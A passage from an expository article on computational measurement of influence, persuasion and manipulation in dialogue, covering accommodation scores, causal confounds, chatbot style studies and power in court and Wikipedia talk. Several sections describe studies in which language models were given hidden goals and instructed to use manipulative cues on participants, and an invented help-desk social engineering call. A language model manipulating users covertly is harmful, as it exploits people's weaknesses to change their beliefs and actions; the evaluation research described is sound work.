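# Measuring social influence and persuasion in dialogue by computational methods

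## Deciding what counts as influence

Social influence in dialogue is the change people cause in each other by talking. A speaker may change how an interlocutor (the other person or machine in a conversation) speaks, what they believe, or what they later do. Researchers use computational methods to measure these changes in records of talk and in experiments. They count words in court transcripts and online forums, survey people's opinions before and after a chat, train programs to recognise manipulative messages, and have language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, argue with people or with one another. Linguists, psychologists, security specialists and AI developers all do this kind of work, and they often mean different things by "influence".

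### Speech, belief and action

In an invented example, a woman calls a company's IT help desk pretending to be Dana from finance. She says that her password has stopped working and that payroll closes in twenty minutes. Sam answers politely and at some length, but soon he is using short sentences like hers and saying "we" instead of "I". When he asks for her employee number, she says it is on the laptop she can't open, and that nobody will get paid on time if they wait for it. Sam resets the password and reads her the new one.

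Sam's way of speaking became more like the caller's, which linguists call accommodation, and a researcher can see this from the transcript alone. Sam also came to believe that he was talking to a colleague. The transcript contains only hints of that belief, so a researcher has to ask him about it, for instance by having him rate the statement "the caller works in finance" from 0 to 100 before and after the call. His belief shift is the later rating minus the earlier one. Sam also reset a password, which the company's system logs.

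One of these changes can happen without the others. Sam might match the caller's rhythm out of courtesy while growing more suspicious, or reset the password without forming any view about who she is, because his manager times the calls. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) had 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India either talk to a language model with a hidden goal or read a set of cards, and recorded beliefs and actions separately. On health and public policy, participants in India strengthened their beliefs less often than those in the other two countries, but more often committed themselves to an action or gave up money for it. Measuring only beliefs would therefore have given the wrong ranking of the three countries for behaviour.

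Chawla, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Social Influence Dialogue Systems*, define social influence as a change in thoughts, feelings, attitudes or behaviours resulting from interaction, and add that researchers only measure proxies for it, such as the final price in a negotiation. They would also record what the partner thinks of the speaker afterwards, since a buyer who gets a good deal but ends up hated by the seller has arguably failed. Research on style also needs to count changes in language, so influence here means a change in one participant's language, belief or behaviour caused by another participant's talk.

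### Persuasion, manipulation and social engineering

A person can influence others without meaning to. Persuasion is an intentional attempt to change someone's beliefs or behaviour through communication, whether or not it succeeds. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) includes intention in its definition. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) leaves it out and requires instead that the target could in principle resist. Jones and Bergen are wary of terms that depend on intention because scholars dispute whether a language model intends anything.

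Both papers divide persuasion into rational persuasion, which works openly through reasons and evidence, and manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. Jones and Bergen classify deception as manipulation through false beliefs. Other authors use "persuasion" only for the rational kind. Jones and Bergen prefer the broader use because people and machines trying to change someone's mind usually mix rational and manipulative methods, and because some methods, such as selectively presenting true facts, fall between the two.

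The caller's words to Sam are manipulation because they are false. If the real Dana had said the same sentences on a real payroll day, she would have been giving Sam relevant reasons to hurry. No analysis of the transcript alone could tell the two calls apart, which limits every program for detecting manipulation in text.

Social engineering is manipulation aimed at getting a person to give up information, money or access. The US standards agency NIST collects several official definitions in its glossary entry *social engineering*, one of which is simply an attempt to trick someone into revealing information such as a password. It is unclear how much trickery this requires. In 2025 the bleach maker Clorox sued its IT contractor, Cognizant, over a 2023 cyberattack. According to Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025), Clorox alleges that a hacker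 phoned the service desk, asked for employees' passwords and got them without any check on who was calling. Cognizant says Clorox hired it for a narrow help-desk service, which it performed reasonably. Maxie Reynolds, a security expert not involved in the case, wanted to see the full transcripts before judging, but said that if the caller only had to ask, "that's not social engineering". That may be too strict, because a caller who asks for an employee's password as though it were their own has already misled the listener, if only by implication.

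The philosopher Robert Noggle, whose work recent evaluation papers cite, gave a fuller account of manipulation in 1996. He described it as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), a belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on what matters less. Sam falls short in all three ways: he believes a falsehood, is more alarmed than he should be, and watches the clock when he should be worrying about the missing employee number.

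Nagging and peer pressure are harder for this account to cover, since they need not involve trickery. Noggle's later "Mistake Account" (2025) therefore treats manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, and counts acting against one's own better judgement as a mistake too. It would cover Sam if he knew he ought to insist on the number but gave way because the caller kept pressing him. Whether pressure works like that is an open question, as is whose standards decide that a belief or emotion is faulty. If the standards are the manipulator's own, a researcher has to find out what the caller thought, and it is doubtful that a language model has such thoughts.

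Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulation must be hidden. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that the target must be unaware of the influence and unable to easily become aware of it. Their view fits Sam's case and clearly distinguishes manipulation from coercion, which is open. Klenk acknowledges that advantage in *(Online) Manipulation* but rejects the view. He borrows the case of a father who does not want his daughter to visit New York and repeatedly tells her that her parents will be "sick with fear", knowing how guilty she will feel. She cancels the trip. The father hides nothing, yet most people would say he manipulated her.

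Defenders can reply that only the intention has to be secret, but a teenager who nags for a new phone, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hides neither the influence nor its aim. Klenk proposes carelessness as the mark of manipulation, meaning that the manipulator does not care whether the method shows the other person any reasons. Shlomo Cohen abandons a strict definition and treats manipulation as a matter of degree, with hiddenness as one of several typical features.

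The disagreement affects what researchers count. Akbulut and colleagues include appeals to guilt and pressure to conform among their eight manipulative cues, and a speaker can use both openly. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits vulnerabilities, although they do not require every case to show every feature in their taxonomy. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) says that manipulation "often" operates covertly. The father's remarks would count as manipulative on Akbulut and colleagues' list but would be at best doubtful under Shen and colleagues' definition. For comparing measurements, it is safer to limit the term to hidden influence that exploits a person's weaknesses or false beliefs instead of engaging their reasoning, and to give open pressure a separate label.

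On any of these views, manipulation is a way of trying to influence someone, whether or not it works. In Akbulut and colleagues' conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative cue when it was instructed to use such cues, compared with 8.8% when it was given only a covert goal. The two groups of listeners did not differ detectably in what they believed or did afterwards.

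### What would have happened otherwise

To say that the caller influenced Sam is to say more than that he reset the password after she spoke. The claim compares what he did with what he would have done without her message. Write Y(1) for Sam's action if he hears the payroll story and Y(0) for his action if he does not, with 1 for a reset and 0 for a refusal. The influence of the story on Sam is

Y(1) − Y(0).

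Only one of the two calls takes place, so nobody can observe this difference for Sam. A researcher can, however, estimate its average over many people.

The researcher must also define "without the message." Suppose a help desk resets 90 of every 100 passwords when callers simply ask, and 93 when they add a story about payroll. The caller's influence is very large compared with no call, but the story adds only three percentage points to a plain request. If Clorox's allegations are right, its contractor's help desk also reset passwords for callers who simply asked, so an elaborate lie would have made little difference.

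Researchers face the same choice in real experiments. Akbulut and colleagues' control group read cards that favoured one side, so the reported effects are what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. In the health study the cards were unusually persuasive, which may partly explain why the model looked weak there.

In data that don't come from an experiment, other processes can look the same as influence. One is homophily, the tendency of similar people to talk to each other. Suppose employees who dislike following procedure prefer to call Sam at the help desk, who dislikes it too. A year of call logs will show careless callers followed by careless password resets, even though no caller ever changed Sam's habits. Another is a shared situation, which *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls environmental confounding. People with ties to each other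 also tend to live through the same events. If the company's login system fails one morning, callers and help-desk staff will all sound hurried, and Sam will reset passwords all day whatever anyone says to him.

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) illustrates the problem with two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Joey's example may have inspired Ian, they may be friends because both love thrills, or the bridge may be collapsing. The difference matters because restraining Joey would help keep Ian on the bridge only if Joey influences him.

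Shalizi and Thomas argue that observation alone cannot settle whether one person influenced another. Suppose an unrecorded trait, such as a dislike of procedure, affects both whom people talk to and what they do. A caller's past conduct is then evidence about her trait, and the fact that she rings Sam is evidence that he resembles her in it. Because the trait also affects Sam's conduct, her past conduct predicts his, even if she has never influenced him. Controlling for recorded traits removes the problem only if they capture everything in the unrecorded trait that affects the choice of partner, or everything in it that affects conduct. One careful study of instant-messaging users matched people on 46 characteristics, but Shalizi and Thomas point out that an unrecorded trait could still account for part of the "contagion" it found.

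A shared topic can similarly distort measures of style. In *Understanding Confounding Effects in Linguistic Coordination*, Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014) imagine that Alice and Bob exchange short remarks in one conversation and long ones in another because the subjects differ. If the two conversations are pooled, long remarks will tend to follow long remarks, even though neither speaker is responding to the other's length. This affects measures of style because a longer reply is more likely to contain an article or a preposition. In 51,498 utterances from the US Supreme Court, the measured link between one speaker's use of articles and the next speaker's fell to about a fifth of its original size when Gao and colleagues controlled for the length of the reply.

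They shuffled one speaker's replies within each conversation to test whether topic also explained the link in length. Shuffling keeps the topic but destroys the order of the turns, so any link that remains can come from the topic alone. The link weakened markedly, which means the speakers were also adjusting to each other turn by turn. Sam's short sentences would need the same check before anyone attributed them to the caller's influence, because people may simply use short sentences when talking about a locked account.

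### Tools and families of measurement

A *conditional probability* is the probability of one thing given another. If Sam says "we" in 20% of all his replies but in 30% of those that directly follow a "we" from the caller, the conditional probability is 30%. Style scores start from the gap between the conditional probability and the overall one.

A *correlation* is a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two quantities rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no such tendency. *Rank correlation*, usually Spearman's, uses only the order of the items, which helps when two scores have different units. Dementaviciute and colleagues used it to compare nine automated tests of persuasiveness, all run on the same fifteen language models. One test counts dollars donated, for example, while another counts changes of stance. Among the eight tests that gave repeatable results, the average rank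 correlation was only 0.25, and seven different models came first across the nine tests. A claim that one model is more persuasive than another therefore means little unless the reader knows which test it is based on.

*Random assignment* means that chance decides who receives which message. A researcher might toss a coin before each practice call to a help desk and tell the payroll story only if it lands heads. Employees who hear the story will then be similar, on average, to those who do not in temperament, acquaintances and circumstances, including any that nobody recorded. Any difference in resets beyond what chance would produce can therefore be attributed to the story. Randomised experiments can support causal claims for this reason, while call logs cannot.

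A *language model* can play several parts in a measurement. It can be the persuader, whose effect on people is being measured. It can be the persuadee, the party to be persuaded, which costs little and avoids the use of human subjects. Or it can be a judge model, which scores text in place of a human rater. A judge model needs checking against people. To test theirs, Akbulut and colleagues collected 5,401 annotations from crowd-workers, along with others from experts. Smaller programs can label text too. In *Ten Social Dimensions of Conversations and Relationships*, Choi, Aiello and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on sentences that paid annotators had marked for qualities such as power, trust and support. Such a classifier can flag the authority in a caller's tone, but its output doesn't show whether Sam gave way to it.

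| Family | What it observes | Data it needs | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style scores | Whether a reply repeats features of the previous turn | Transcripts with speakers and turn order | Changes of belief or action; influence, unless the analyst rules out topic and length |
| Text labels | Social qualities that a message expresses, such as power or trust | Messages with human labels | Whether the message changed anyone |
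| Group and network estimates | Who speaks or acts after whom | Timed records of contacts and conduct | Influence as distinct from homophily, without strong assumptions |
| Randomised experiments | Belief shift and actions after a conversation | Participants whom chance assigns to messages | Effects in settings, countries or periods outside the study |
| Simulated listeners | A model persuadee's answers, or a judge model's score | Language models and a set of tasks | Whether people would respond in the same way |
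| Detectors of manipulation and fraud | Tactics visible in a message or conversation | Labelled examples of harmful and harmless talk | Facts outside the text, such as who is really calling; whether the tactic worked |

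## Scoring how far a speaker adopts the other's style

Communication accommodation theory describes changes like Sam's short sentences and his switch to "we". The psychologist Howard Giles began developing the theory in the 1970s, at first to explain how people alter their accents to suit whoever they are talking to. Speakers may converge (become more like the other person), diverge, or carry on as before. They may diverge to make a point. *An Unsupervised Dynamic Bayesian Network Approach to Measuring Speech Style Accommodation* (Jain, McDonough and colleagues, 2012) cites a study in which Welsh speakers answering an English surveyor broadened their accents when their ethnic identity was challenged.

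Researchers disagree about why people converge. Most explanations are social (speakers want approval or want to make themselves clear), but convergence may also be a reflex. *Chameleons in imagined conversations* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee, 2011) describes an experiment in which researchers phoned shopkeepers and asked "At what time does your shop close?" The shopkeepers were more likely to answer "At five o'clock" than "five o'clock", though they had little to gain by pleasing a stranger. Echoing a caller's prepositions therefore does not show that a speaker likes or believes the caller.

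People can converge on one feature while diverging on another, and one side may do all the adapting. *Mark My Words! Linguistic Style Accommodation in Social Media* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Gamon and Dumais, 2011) reviews studies that found each pattern. In one, women talking to men converged on how often they paused but diverged on laughter. In another, Americans adjusted how often they said "uh-huh" to match Japanese interlocutors, who did not reciprocate. A single score for how alike two people sound would hide both patterns, so computational methods usually score each feature separately and in each direction. Sam's adaptation to the caller therefore gets a separate score from the caller's adaptation to Sam.

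### From transcript to score

Most of this work counts function words, such as articles, prepositions and pronouns. They make up only about 0.05% of the English vocabulary but an estimated 55% of the words people use. They carry little information about the topic, speakers hardly notice them, and any particular one can usually be avoided. A film character who says "It doesn't make much difference where you are" could equally have said "It doesn't really matter where you are", which avoids the quantifier "much". Researchers generally take their word lists from LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a program that sorts words into classes. Some methods for recorded speech need no word lists. Jain and colleagues, for example, summarise the pitch, loudness and voice quality of each turn and use a statistical model to find the styles.

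The usual procedure has four steps.

1. Pair each message with the reply to it, keeping the two directions apart. Sam's replies to the caller go in one pile and her replies to him in another. (In a group it may be unclear who is answering whom, which calls for other models.)
2. For each class of function word, mark whether the message contains at least one word from the class, and do the same for the reply. "The" answered by "a" counts as a match, because both are articles.
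3. For each speaker, interlocutor and class, compute the coordination score:

   P(reply has the feature | message has the feature) − P(reply has the feature).

4. Average the scores over classes and speakers.

A positive score means the speaker uses the feature more than usual right after the other person uses it, and a negative score means the speaker uses it less.

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee did not use an ordinary correlation because it counts two different cases equally against a pair of speakers. In the first, one person uses an article and the other does not, which is a failure to accommodate. In the second, one person says "What?" and the reply contains an article. This is not a failure, since nobody expects the answer to a one-word question to avoid articles.

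The averaging in step 4 also involves choices. *Echoes of power* (2011), a study of group conversations, gives every speaker equal weight so that a few talkative people do not dominate the result. Some speakers will have too few exchanges for a score on every class. An analyst can leave them out, fill the gap with the group's average, or fill it with the speaker's own average on other classes. Each option assumes something about the missing scores, so it is worth checking whether the result holds under all three.

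### What to subtract

Take 1,000 exchanges in which one person writes and another replies. Of the messages, 400 contain an article, and so do 280 of the replies to those 400. Of the replies to the other 600 messages, 360 contain one. The conditional probability is 280/400 = 0.70. The overall rate is (280 + 360)/1,000 = 0.64. The coordination score is

0.70 − 0.64 = 0.06.

An analyst could instead subtract the rate after messages *without* an article, which is 360/600 = 0.60. That gives 0.10. Both figures describe the same conversation. They differ because the overall rate already includes the 280 replies that followed an article, so subtracting it removes part of the effect. Doyle, Yurovsky and Frank (2016), in *A robust framework for estimating linguistic alignment in Twitter conversations*, show that the two are linked by simple arithmetic:

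score = (1 − P(message has the feature)) × (rate after messages with it − rate after messages without it).

Here that is 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06. The coordination score therefore depends on how often the *other* person uses the feature, even if the replier's behaviour stays exactly the same:

| Share of messages with an article | Overall rate in replies | Score against the overall rate | Score against replies to messages without one |
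|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Scores for different kinds of words are hard to compare because they depend on how common the words are. In the tweets that Doyle and colleagues analysed, 58% contained a preposition but only 14% contained a word like "we" or "us". Suppose people were ten percentage points more likely to use each type after a message that contained it than after one that didn't. The scores would be 0.042 for prepositions and 0.086 for "we", so people would seem to adopt "we" about twice as readily. Scores are distorted in the same way when one speaker writes longer messages than the other, because longer messages are more likely to contain any type of word.

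A claim of influence needs a comparison with what the replier does when the supposed cause is absent. Subtracting the rate after messages without the feature comes closer to this than subtracting the overall rate, which most published figures use. Reporting the four underlying counts with a score lets readers calculate either version.

### Tweets and film scripts

The score first appeared in the Twitter study by Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues. Earlier work on accommodation had relied on laboratory experiments and small collections of transcripts. An existing set of 1.3 million Twitter conversations was large enough but had too few conversations per user, only about four. The team therefore picked out pairs of users in which each person had started at least two conversations with the other, and collected everything the pair had said to each other in public. This gave 215,000 conversations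 between 2,200 pairs.

The main concern was background similarity, which homophily can produce. Friends who already write alike will seem to accommodate each other if an analyst compares their tweets with those of random strangers. The study avoids this by computing both halves of the score from one person's replies to one other person. If Bob always fills his tweets to Alice with pronouns, his rate after her pronouns is high, but so is the overall rate that the analyst subtracts. The score moves away from zero only if his pronoun rate differs between replies to Alice's tweets with pronouns and replies to her other tweets.

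The average score was positive for thirteen of the fourteen main classes of function word. The exception was second-person pronouns, which is unsurprising because someone addressed as "you" replies as "I" or "me". Tentative words such as "maybe" produced more accommodation than words of certainty such as "always". The baseline calculation probably does not explain this difference, because tentative words were more common in the tweets Doyle and colleagues studied, which would tend to lower their score.

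Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues also subtracted each person's score from the other's to see who influenced whom, and concluded that most pairs were unbalanced. That conclusion is weaker because they tested whether the higher scores in each pair differed on average from the lower ones. The averages would differ even if every pair were perfectly balanced, since estimates from a few dozen tweets vary by chance and one of the two always comes out higher.

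Working within pairs removes only the similarity that stays constant. As Gao and colleagues object, a change of topic can still make two people's use of function words rise and fall together.

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee studied film scripts to help answer whether speakers converge for social benefit or out of habit. The person who writes a character's reply gets none of the social benefit of accommodating, so if characters converge anyway, the habit must be part of how writers imagine conversation. The study covered 220,579 exchanges from 617 films and applied the same score to nine classes of function word. Characters converged on all nine, though less than Twitter users did.

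To test whether a shared topic could explain this, they compared replies with earlier lines that were not adjacent. Suppose two characters, Ann and Ben, take turns speaking, and Ann goes first. The ordinary score relates Ann's first line to Ben's first line, while the test relates it to Ben's second. Both of Ben's lines belong to the same scene and probably concern the same subject, so if topic alone explained the effect, the two scores should be about equal. The score fell for every class of word when they skipped a turn, in some cases dramatically. It also fell when they shuffled each character's lines within a conversation.

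Topic and setting therefore can't account for the whole score, but they may account for some of it, and the test does not isolate the part that is influence. Topics drift from line to line, so lines separated by a skipped turn are slightly less related than adjacent ones. Adjacent lines are also often a question and its answer, which share grammar for reasons other than influence. The skipped-turn test takes little effort and is worth running on a new set of transcripts, along with a comparison of replies of similar length.

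### Conversations with few messages

The Twitter study dropped any pair with fewer than ten replies to messages containing the feature. In many datasets, this rule would discard too many pairs. In Doyle and colleagues' collection, for example, many pairs exchanged only two messages. The rule also makes the sample less representative, because people who write to each other constantly are not typical of people who talk online.

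Without such a rule, the score is crude. If only three of the messages Bob replied to contain an article, his conditional probability can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and one different reply moves it by a third. Averaging over thousands of pairs reduces the noise, but the score still depends on how common the feature is. It also has a ceiling, because someone who already uses prepositions in 90% of replies can raise that rate by at most ten percentage points, however strongly the other person affects them.

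Doyle and colleagues tested how much this matters by simulating conversations with known effects. They created 500 pairs with an average of five exchanges each, and set how much a given feature in a message would raise or lower the chance of that feature in the reply. The coordination score rose with the true effect, but less for common features than for rare ones, so two features with the same true effect could get quite different scores. The relationship was also nonlinear at the extremes.

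In a second simulation they built messages word by word, between 1 and 25 words long, and tested other popular measures. The most striking failure was that of *language style matching*, which psychologists have used to predict whether speed daters will want to see each other again. For one class of words, with p(A) and p(B) as the two speakers' rates of use, it is

1 − |p(A) − p(B)| / (p(A) + p(B)).

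In the simulation, the style-matching score was highest when neither speaker adapted to the other. The simulated speakers all started with the same habits, so a speaker who responded to the other moved away from their shared rate of word use. Doyle and colleagues also imagine a replier who uses a word only when the other person has not. If both use it half the time, their score is 1, the maximum. The score measures similarity, which may suit a study of dating, but it cannot show that one person changed the other's style.

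Their alternative, the Hierarchical Alignment Model, makes two changes. The first is to measure the effect in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. In the worked example, the log-odds of an article in the reply are 0.41 after a message without one (ln(0.60/0.40)) and 0.85 after a message with one (ln(0.70/0.30)). The effect is the difference, 0.44, which does not depend on how many messages contained an article. A high starting rate does not limit it either. For someone who already uses articles in 90% of replies, an effect of 0.44 means a rise to about 93%, which is small in percentage points but counts as the same amount of accommodation.

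The other change concerns pairs with little data. The model assumes that each pair's effect is drawn from a bell curve around its group's average, and that the group's effect is drawn from another curve around the average for that class of words. It estimates all the levels together. A pair with hundreds of exchanges gets an estimate close to its own record, while a pair with three gets one near the group's average unless there is very strong evidence against it. Researchers can therefore keep every pair, and a few chance matches can't produce an enormous score.

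In both simulations, the model's estimates increased almost linearly with the true effect, regardless of the feature's frequency. The test somewhat favoured the model because Doyle and colleagues generated the effects in log-odds, the scale the model also uses. On 228,923 real tweets, both the plain score and the model showed accommodation on all fourteen word classes, but their values correlated at only 0.40. Whether people appear to accommodate more on one class than another therefore depends a good deal on the method. The model also detected differences linked to social status that the plain score missed.

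The repair works better for groups than for individuals. If Sam and the caller exchange six messages, the model's estimate for them will mostly reflect how other people talk, so it would be poor evidence about Sam. The model also still marks only whether each message contains a given type of word. That does little harm with tweets, but nearly every message of several hundred words contains an article, a preposition and a pronoun, which leaves hardly any variation to measure.

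### People and chatbots

Chatbots write messages of just that length, and they also make it possible to ask whether accommodation depends on having a human interlocutor. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2025) tested whether the models themselves accommodate. The study had sixteen open language models replace one speaker, from the sixth turn on, in existing conversations from everyday dialogues, films and radio interviews. It then compared each model's reply with what the human had said at the same point. In 38 of 48 combinations of model and dataset, the models reused significantly more of the previous speaker's words than the human did. Models further trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, generally converged less than those without this training, although they repeated more names.

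Some of the excess came from using style matching as the measure for function words. Models without that further training seemed to over-converge on quantifiers such as "some" and "few", but the largest of them rarely used quantifiers, whether or not the previous speaker had used any. Only 27% of the original human replies contained a quantifier, so a speaker who avoids them will look well matched most of the time.

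In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) applied the coordination score in both directions to WildChat, a collection of real conversations that ChatGPT users agreed to share. For comparison, the study also scored conversations between people from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations, and from a technical support channel for the Ubuntu operating system. The noun scores cover the hundred most frequent nouns in each collection that passed a filter for having synonyms.

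| Who is replying | Function words | Nouns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, to its users | .068 | .442 |
| Users, to ChatGPT | .035 | .141 |
| People, to each other (DailyDialog) | .036 | .132 |
| People asking for help (Ubuntu) | .022 | .104 |
| People giving help (Ubuntu) | .020 | .103 |

ChatGPT scored about twice as high as its users on function words and three times as high on nouns. The users' scores were close to those of people talking to people. One exception was negation words such as "not" and "never", on which users scored .081 and people talking to people scored near zero. ChatGPT also scored higher than its users in all eight languages that Blevins examined, including Turkish and Chinese.

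The direction of the result is plausible, but message length may account for much of its size. In another sample from WildChat, the median user message was 18 words or word pieces long and the median model reply was 271. Suppose that 95% of ChatGPT's messages and 50% of users' messages contain an article, and that in 485 of 1,000 exchanges in either direction, both messages contain one. ChatGPT's score would then be 485/500 − 0.95 = .020, and the users' score would be 485/950 − 0.50 = .011. ChatGPT would seem to accommodate nearly twice as much as users, even though the counts were the same in both directions.

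The same arithmetic makes it harder to compare these scores with those from human conversation, where messages are much shorter. The noun scores also reflect subject matter as well as style. For example, "code" is one of the hundred English nouns, and a person who asks for help with code will get an answer that contains the word.

Blevins's chats come only from GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, two 2023 models that OpenAI has since replaced. The human comparisons are all in English. The finding that users treat ChatGPT much as they treat people is therefore based on two English collections and one scoring method.

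Studies disagree on whether users adapt *more* as a conversation goes on. Blevins found no consistent trend from turn to turn. Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026), in *Who Accommodates Whom?*, found a small one in 1,319 English WildChat conversations with a later model, GPT-4o. They measured how often ten classes of function word appeared in each turn. They then compared each turn's similarity to the previous turn with its similarity to a random turn by the same kind of speaker in another conversation. The difference, which shows how much a speaker resembles their own interlocutor in particular, was 1.8 times as large for the model as for the user.

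The model's gap was widest in its first reply, then settled at a lower level. The users' gap grew slowly over ten turns, and only first-person singular pronouns and "you" accounted for the growth. This growth was strongest in open-ended chats and absent when people asked for help with programming. In recorded phone calls between strangers, similarity tended to fall slightly over time, although speech and typing differ too much for a clean comparison.

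Both results can be right. Blevins tests whether a word in one message makes it more likely in the next, and that tendency can stay constant while two people's overall habits slowly grow more alike. Still, the trend that Chen and colleagues report is slight. Similarity rose in only 50.2% of the conversations, and the trend was no longer statistically significant when they left out the first of the ten turns.

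They suggest that users drift towards GPT-4o's usual manner, which has few "I"s. But this should also make users more similar to GPT-4o's replies in *other* conversations, and overall similarity to those stayed flat. The cause seems to be particular to each conversation. It could be accommodation, or a change of subject that affects both sides, as when a user stops describing a problem and starts a role-play.

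Experiments that vary the chatbot would help decide this. *Mind the Style* (2026) examined how a chatbot's style affected people doing a navigation task. The length of their messages, their general style and their use of positive words showed no clear sign of convergence. They did converge on some features, but the task may explain this, because a person following a route has to mention streets and numbers regardless of the chatbot's style. In a cooperative word game, *Human Alignment* found that people referred to themselves more with a language model than with a human partner. They also adapted in a different pattern, which varied with what they *believed* their partner to be.

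## Testing whether style reveals power

Communication accommodation theory holds that people adapt their speech to win approval. A lawyer has more reason to please a judge than the judge has to please the lawyer, so the lawyer should adapt more, and a researcher might be able to tell the two apart from their articles and prepositions alone. The opposite prediction is also reasonable, since a powerful person may adapt to others in order to be understood. For a long time the evidence was thin, and included a study of the American talk-show host Larry King, who matched his vocal pitch to high-status guests more than to others, and 15 transcripts of Richard Nixon talking with three aides during the Watergate affair.

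*Echoes of power* tested two hypotheses on far more data:

- People adapt more towards powerful interlocutors than towards less powerful ones.
- Powerful people adapt less than others do.

Either can be true without the other, because the coordination score measures each direction separately. For example, everyone might adapt more to judges while judges adapt as much as anyone else.

The study also draws on sociology to distinguish two kinds of power. Status comes from a formal role or a reputation. Dependence arises when one person needs something that the other can give or withhold. The same person often has both kinds of power, but not always. Suppose Dana from finance is senior to Sam at the help desk but depends on him for her password. The two hypotheses then make no clear prediction about whether Dana or Sam should adapt more.

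### Wikipedia editors and Supreme Court lawyers

Wikipedia's volunteer editors discuss their work on public talk pages. Some are administrators, who are chosen in public elections and can delete pages and block other users. Across 240,436 exchanges, editors adapted more when replying to administrators than when replying to other editors, which is consistent with the first hypothesis. But administrators also adapted more than ordinary editors did, which contradicts the second hypothesis.

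Personality may explain the contradiction, because people who seek and win elections are unusual. Editors who later became administrators already adapted more than other editors before they ran. During the elections, winning candidates adapted more than losing ones.

To separate power from personality, the researchers compared administrators' conversations before and after their election. Once elected, administrators adapted less to other people, and other people adapted more to them. The largest change came in the second month. Losing candidates adapted more after the election.

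This comparison controls for stable traits, but promotion changes more than status. New administrators post more than before, and they write about different subjects, such as blocking users. Candidates also need votes, so the drop after promotion may reflect the end of their dependence on other editors. The drop is also not very robust. It was statistically significant under two of the study's three ways of handling missing scores, and of the eight classes of function word, only auxiliary verbs showed a significant drop on their own.

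Both hypotheses held in the Supreme Court data, which cover 50,389 exchanges between 11 Justices and 311 lawyers in 204 cases. Lawyers adapted more to Justices than Justices did to lawyers, and more to the Chief Justice than to the other Justices.

Dependence had a similar effect. A lawyer has more to gain from persuading a Justice who leans towards the other side, and lawyers adapted more to the Justices who later voted against them. Those Justices also adapted less to the lawyers than friendlier Justices did. In Wikipedia's election debates, editors adapted more to people who had voted the other way. But disagreement also changes what people talk about, so these comparisons don't completely isolate dependence.

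Female lawyers adapted more to the Justices than male lawyers did, and the Justices adapted more to male lawyers than to female lawyers. These scores fit two explanations. The court may have treated women as having lower status, or men and women may adapt differently regardless of status.

### Predicting who has the higher status

If the link between style and power is general, a program that learns it from Wikipedia should also work on dialogue from court. The researchers used three kinds of information to train classifiers to identify which of two people had higher status. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

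| Information the program used | Trained and tested on Wikipedia | Trained and tested on the court | Trained on the court, tested on Wikipedia | Trained on Wikipedia, tested on the court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who adapts more to whom | 57.7% | 70.4% | 57.1% | 55.0% |
| Rates of function words and average message length | 59.2% | 51.4% | 50.0% | 51.9% |
| All words | 51.4% | 99.5% | 45.2% | 40.1% |

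The program that used all words was almost perfect on court dialogue because lawyers say things like "Your honor", but when it applied what it had learned there to Wikipedia, it did worse than chance. Only the information about who adapts to whom beat chance both when the program was trained on court dialogue and tested on Wikipedia and when the two were swapped.

The program's accuracy is only 57.1%, however, so it gets about 43 of every 100 pairs wrong. The researchers also left out pairs that had talked too little for a full set of scores, so the result does not extend to strangers who exchange a few messages. They describe the exercise as a test of whether the pattern carries over to a new setting, which is a fair use of it, but it would be a poor way to identify the boss in a particular conversation.

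### How message length can imitate power

A longer message is more likely to contain any given type of word. Suppose 6% of words are articles and they occur at random. The chance that a message of n words contains at least one article is then 1 − 0.94ⁿ, which is 27% for 5 words, 71% for 20 words and 95% for 50 words.

Now imagine a judge who makes equal numbers of 5-word and 20-word remarks in no particular order. The lawyer answers short remarks with 5 words and long ones with 20. Neither of them responds to the other's articles. Overall, 49% of the lawyer's replies contain an article. But a remark from the judge that contains one is probably long, so the reply is probably long too, and 59% of the replies to such remarks contain an article. The lawyer's coordination score is therefore

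0.59 − 0.49 = 0.10.

The judge's score towards the lawyer is zero, because the length of the judge's remarks doesn't depend on the length of the lawyer's. The lawyer seems to defer to the judge's style only because long questions got long answers.

Lawyers also talk more than Justices, so their remarks are more likely to contain any given feature. A speaker's coordination score shrinks when the other person uses a feature often, so the Justices would score lower than the lawyers even if both sides adapted equally.

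When Gao and colleagues controlled for reply length in the same two datasets, the imbalance between lawyers and Justices became much weaker, and so did the smaller imbalance between ordinary editors and administrators.

Xu, Cole and Reitter (2018), in *Not that much power*, went further with a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effects of several things at once. Their basic model predicts whether a type of word appears in a reply:

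log-odds = b₀ + b₁ × count + b₂ × power + b₃ × count × power.

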